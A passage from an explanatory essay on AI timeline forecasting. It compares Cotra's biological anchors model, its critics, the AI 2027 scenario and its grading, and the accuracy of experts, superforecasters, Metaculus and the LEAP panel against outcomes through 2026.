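| 2044 | 3 × 10³¹ | $430 billion | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 3.3 × 10³¹ |

In 2025 the requirement is more than ten million times what anyone can afford. The gap closes in 2044, a few years after algorithmic progress has reached its limit. (This simplified version uses only the median requirement and treats the limits as hard stops.)

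If the network can instead learn from tasks lasting seconds or minutes, the short-horizon requirement applies, for which Cotra assumed a slower algorithmic trend, and the date becomes earlier, 2036. If it needs tasks lasting about a year, the date becomes later, 2063, even though Cotra allowed a larger algorithmic gain in that case. A judgement about what kind of practice an AI system needs therefore shifts the date by 27 years.

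With all the anchors combined, the model gave about a 46% chance of transformative AI by 2050, and Cotra stated a median of about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040. She had come to think AI that can automate AI research could be enough to start the transformation, and that short training horizons were more likely to be enough for such work. This is the same kind of change as the move from 2044 to 2036 in the example. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, supposed that her timelines were probably even shorter by then.

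### Whose judgement goes in

Cotra was open about how much of the model was judgement, writing that the weights depend on "intuitive priors that may differ from person to person". She put an 80% chance on the long-horizon anchor, or one requiring less compute, being enough, but could see how someone might say one in three. She had not looked into the evolution estimate very thoroughly. A reader with no view on these matters has to accept the numbers because they are Cotra's, and so still defers to her, but on many small judgements instead of one date.

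Readers who do have a view can get very different answers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the AI Futures Project, set each input in the same spreadsheet to the value he thought right and got a median of around 2030. He praised the model for helping him refine and sometimes change his intuitions, but agreed that intuition still played a central role.

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* made a similar substitution, using superforecasters' answers from a 2022 forecasting tournament. The superforecasters expected the largest training run to cost about $35 million in 2024, whereas Cotra expected $1 billion in 2025. They also expected hardware spending to grow much more slowly than she did. Their inputs moved the model's median to about 2090. Even so, the model gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, while the same superforecasters, asked directly, gave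 3.75%. They evidently did not reach their forecast by a method like Cotra's. The gap shows that people can supply a model's inputs without accepting its output, but not which figure is better.

An explicit model at least makes it easy to find where forecasters disagree. Two people who answer 2030 and 2050 in a survey learn only that they are twenty years apart. Kokotajlo and Cotra could compare their spreadsheets line by line, and much of their disagreement was about how much computation training would take with 2020 algorithms.

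### Yudkowsky's critique

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, rejected the whole approach in 2021. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), he thought that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that we can infer little about how much one needs from how much the other needs. In his view, how much a machine needs depends mostly on whether anyone knows how to build it, just as nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 but many could in 1920. He also pointed out that forecasters had been making estimates from biology for decades, and he expected that someone would publish another one, putting AGI thirty years away, when it was only two years off.

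Cotra's defenders replied that the model already includes progress in algorithms. That answers part of the critique, since the kind of hardware extrapolation Muehlhauser rejected did not include it. But the model assumes steady improvement, with the required compute halving every two years, while Yudkowsky had in mind a discovery that would make the old requirement irrelevant.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defended a more modest use of the model in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He accepted that nobody would build transformative AI in the way the model assumes, but valued the model for marking out a range of plausible dates. The choice of anchors then matters less at the late end, because if even the evolution anchor becomes affordable, lack of computation is no longer a good reason to expect a long wait. The range has done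 worse at the early end. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026.

Events have supported Cotra on one point and Yudkowsky on another. The 2026 retrospective found that AI had improved mainly through more computation and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra assumed, and that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky described had appeared. But Yudkowsky had also argued that AI would come before 2050, because existing methods might produce it sooner than Cotra thought and, if they didn't, researchers would probably find better ones by then. So far the evidence suggests that existing methods will produce it sooner.

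### Assumed and measured trends

Tom Davidson published an extended version of the model in 2023 that let AI speed up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's measurements, and Astral Codex Ten applied the comparison to Cotra's model as well. The key quantity is effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Cotra and Davidson had expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. (For the years after 2025, the inputs in the worked example give only about 2.6-fold.)

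Their assumptions about spending and hardware prices were fairly close. Their largest error was about algorithms, whose efficiency they expected to grow by about 30% a year but which tripled annually. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to reach a fixed score halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers can't optimise directly for a task no one has achieved yet. Later research found much faster gains on hard tasks than on easy ones like the image test. When Crox put the measured figures into Davidson's model, the model gave a date of 2030.

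The worked example shows that this input matters, but that changing it alone may have no effect. If efficiency triples every year but can only improve a thousandfold, the improvement runs out in 2026 and the date stays at 2044. Removing the limit while keeping Cotra's slower trend moves the date to 2042. Making both changes moves it to 2033, so testing the inputs one at a time would miss most of the effect.

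Cotra had warned that, of the model's four main components, she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* made the related criticism that most of the work had gone into the 2020 requirement, which still spanned more than twenty orders of magnitude, and relatively little into the trends that turn it into a date. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that the model used single values for those trends and so understated its uncertainty. With two more years of data than Cotra had, he also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed.

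Cotra's original median of 2050 now looks about twenty years too late, but critics could find the input most responsible, replace it with a measurement and get a new date. Nobody can do that with the dates of 2047 and 2116 from the survey of AI authors. Checking Cotra's forecast took five years, however, and anyone who relied on it in 2020 would have had no warning beyond her own caveats.

### A successor that can be scored

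The AI Futures Project makes forecasts that can be checked sooner. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over all coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Lifland explained that the scenario's overall pace was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that they had accepted a less likely story so that they could make specific claims.

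Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared those claims with what happened. In February they estimated that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, meaning a year of the scenario took about eighteen months. In July, with more data, they raised the estimate to about 75%, or sixteen months per scenario year.

The results varied by measure. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew at either 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace, depending on the calculation, because the curve the authors originally published contained an error. Averaging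 over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% in February. The authors also graded their own predictions, though they published every prediction and verdict in a spreadsheet for others to check.

Their forecasts changed as evidence came in. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The model behind these dates relied on the length of coding tasks AI could complete. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that nobody knew what task length would amount to full automation, or whether any would. They added estimates based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, and their dates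 became slightly earlier.

Less than three months later, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, surprised them by estimating that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

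All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast, with an even chance of it arriving before 2029. Simple extrapolations in the update put it between July 2027 and mid-2028. The full model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold estimate.

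Their model failed a test within three months, whereas Cotra's took years to fail one. They published the failure with their preliminary guesses at its causes. But the new dates depend heavily on METR's estimate, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher can be checked at the end of 2027.

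## Scored forecasts by AI experts, superforecasters, Metaculus and the public

Since the 2012 study, researchers have asked AI experts, superforecasters and the public to forecast nearer-term events, and enough of the outcomes are now known to compare the groups' accuracy.

### The 2022 tournament

The most direct comparison comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), whose superforecasters supplied the alternative inputs for Cotra's model. Over several months, 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. The organisers' *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, though other accounts reverse these numbers. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters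 get right and wrong* compares the scores.

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The best and worst of these groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. A sample of educated members of the public did clearly worse than the experts, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at roughly the third percentile. Knowledge of the field may not explain this gap, because superforecasters did about as well without it, and participants also had months of discussion and rewards for accuracy.

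The two groups differed more on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the outcomes on three benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
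| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying those ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the same rapid improvement in language models contributed to all four, so together they may be little stronger as evidence than a single outcome, which would favour the experts by perhaps three to one.

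Experts also expected more from climate technology than superforecasters did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Specialists may expect a lot from the technology they work on, which helps their scores when it advances quickly and hurts them when it doesn't. The AI results fit that explanation as well as the idea that AI experts had better information.

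Individual forecasters of either kind failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and assuming that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that never happened. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and none that it beat trend extrapolation. These results cover all the subjects together, but they suggest that a reader does better with the median of a group than with a single expert, and may do as well by extending a trend line.

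### Metaculus

Metaculus is a forecasting website that anyone can join. Its Community Prediction is a median of the forecasters' latest answers, with more weight on recent ones. For years the site also calculated a Metaculus Prediction, which gave extra weight to people with better records. Someone who relies on either figure defers to a formula that combines the forecasts of a crowd, only some of whom are AI experts.

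Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus in 2019. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. Overall, the forecasts were not biased towards fast or slow progress, but forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Prieto doubted that some of the measures other than benchmarks were very informative about AI. For example, the computing questions included a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

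The forecasts were only slightly better than chance. Prieto used a logarithmic score, on which higher is better and spreading probability evenly over the whole range gets zero. The tournament averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all the site's questions with numerical answers, even though it offered prize money. Its questions may have been harder or attracted less effort. A group of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts had averaged 1.77 on an earlier set, but that set included only eleven numerical questions, which were different from the tournament's.

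In 2023, Metaculus also reviewed all its resolved AI questions and rejected a claim that its yes-or-no forecasts were near chance. Their Brier score was 0.207, better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. AI researchers scored almost the same on the 2016 survey's milestones, but the questions differed, so the similar scores do not establish that the two groups forecast equally well. According to Prieto, Metaculus did worse on AI questions than on its questions overall.

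Crowds are more reliable on many other subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often the events happened, but were biased in some highly consequential areas.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The survey that Epoch AI reviewed also asked its 421 participants, junior AI professionals who mostly expected advanced AI to arrive soon, to forecast AI progress by the end of 2025. Their median forecasts were close to the actual results on several benchmarks.

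| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts' baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
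| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Revenue was nearly twice the forecast, which Epoch AI found the most striking result. Part of the error may have come from an outdated starting figure in the survey. But many participants had extrapolated growth of two to three times a year, and revenue grew about 4.8-fold, so their forecasts would have been too low even with a correct starting figure. On Cybench, some participants ignored the existing trend and based their forecasts on how hard the test seemed.

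More eminent forecasters did worse on some of the same kinds of question. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and the public. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most other panellists expected. AI reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. Participants in Epoch AI's survey had made their accurate forecast months before the panel made its much lower one. Credentials were a poor guide to accuracy in this case, but one benchmark can't establish that the survey participants understood AI better, because enthusiasts who always expect fast progress will look good whenever progress is fast.

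The panel also underestimated progress in coding. In late 2025, the median expert expected AI to solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. An OpenAI model scored 33% soon after the survey closed, though that was only five problems out of fifteen.

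In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Todd's ranking of AI experts ahead of superforecasters and the public draws on several of these questions. Todd was reviewing his own forecasts and chose the questions after many results were in. Most of the questions concern mathematics, coding and AI companies' revenue, where progress has been unusually fast. Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by then.

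Todd also concludes that company leaders were too optimistic by "only a little", because what they predicted within six months tended to happen in six to 18 months, up to three times as long as they said. The tournament and LEAP independently support his finding that most forecasters were too slow. His ranking of the groups is less secure, since LEAP's experts and superforecasters usually gave similar answers.

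### What LEAP expects now

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median AGI date of 2050 for the panel's experts and 2047 for its superforecasters. The panel defines AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

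The dates are conditional on AGI arriving this century, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely. If it does, the median expert gives a 25% chance that it comes by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 80% gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the chance would not reach 50% until around 2057, several years after the conditional date. Combining medians from different people in this way is only approximate.

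The question was also about opinion, because panellists forecast when, if ever, more than half of LEAP's own panel would agree that AGI exists. This avoids the need for a decisive test, but the panel might take years to agree about a system that already meets the definition. The panel will also judge its own forecast, so using the result to test the experts requires trusting their verdict that AGI has arrived.

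In 2022 the choice between experts and superforecasters mattered a good deal. In *The case for AGI by 2030*, Todd gave little weight to the superforecasters' 2022 estimates because they predated ChatGPT and came from people who seemed to know little about AI and had proved themselves by forecasting near-term politics. By spring 2026 the superforecasters' date was slightly earlier than the experts', so a reader would now get much the same answer from either group.

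### The Millennium Prize forecast

LEAP's panellists had already made a forecast about mathematics that events soon tested. In August and September 2025, they estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a large prize. The expert medians in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

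On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI model Claude, according to the newsletter Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain a language for computer-checked proofs and its mathematical library, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and Armstrong and Sotala had used it as their example of an insight whose date nobody could estimate.

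The proof is consistent with the 60% forecast, which allowed for any date up to 2040. The 10% forecast for 2027 is more revealing, but events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so a single one cannot establish that the experts were badly calibrated. Todd reports that AI also seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in September 2026, but both results came from the same surge in AI mathematics, so they are not separate tests.

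One early event can still favour some forecasters over others. A quarter of the experts gave the event at least a 50% chance of happening by 2030, and another quarter gave it 10% or less. The proof therefore favours the first quarter over the second by at least five to one. It can't show whether experts forecast better than superforecasters or the public, because all three groups gave much the same probabilities.

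Some of the low forecasts may have reflected the terms of the prize more than the difficulty of the mathematics. At least two years must pass between publishing a solution and receiving the award, and many sceptics argued that this nearly ruled out 2027. Others pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, or argued that current AI could not produce deep new ideas. The past rate of solutions was a poor guide once AI could do the work. The simple rules that did so well in the tournament can fail in the same way. A reader of the panellists' reasons could have seen which forecasts depended on the old rate continuing.

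### From short range to long range

A forecast of when human-level AI will arrive depends on how fast AI is improving and on how far it still has to go. In the simplest case:

Years to AI = D / r

Here r is the yearly progress on some measure and D is the distance left. Suppose two forecasters both expect an index of AI ability to rise by 10 points a year, and it does. One thinks human-level AI is 50 points away and the other thinks it is 300, so the first expects it in 5 years and the second in 30. Their short-range scores are still identical, because scoring forecasts of next year's benchmarks tests estimates of r but provides almost no evidence about D.

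Epoch AI gives Lifland and Ege Erdil as an example of forecasters who disagree in this way. Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmark progress indicates about progress towards human-level AI. In the survey for 2025, people who expected HLMI after 2030 scored slightly better than those who expected it by then, but the difference was not statistically significant.

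The tournament's organisers compared participants' short-range accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100 and found correlations that were all close to zero. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. These results concern risk, not arrival dates, but anyone trying to identify the best long-range forecasters by their short-range scores would face the same difficulty.

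Short-range errors matter if they reflect a lasting mistake about r, the rate of progress. If someone in 2026 expects AGI in 2050, and progress turns out to be one and a half times as fast as they assumed, the 24-year wait shrinks to 16. But the direction of experts' errors has changed. Most of Michie's respondents in 1972 gave dates that were too early, the researchers surveyed in 2016 had the pace about right over the next six years, and those who made forecasts from 2022 onwards mostly expected slower progress than occurred. Moving today's expert dates earlier to correct for the latest error would assume that the error will continue.

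Direct tests over long periods are rare. Prieto found no sign that accuracy fell as questions ran from under a year to about two years, but a forecast for 2050 looks much further ahead. *Long range subjective probability* scores forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons, some of which had no final answer until 2022. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, so expertise can help over 25 years on some questions. But the researchers chose things that change slowly and have known causes, to give forecasters a fair chance. The arrival of human-level AI is a new kind of event, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls extending track-record methods to such distant questions an open problem.

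The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. In 2022, the experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters gave it 1%.
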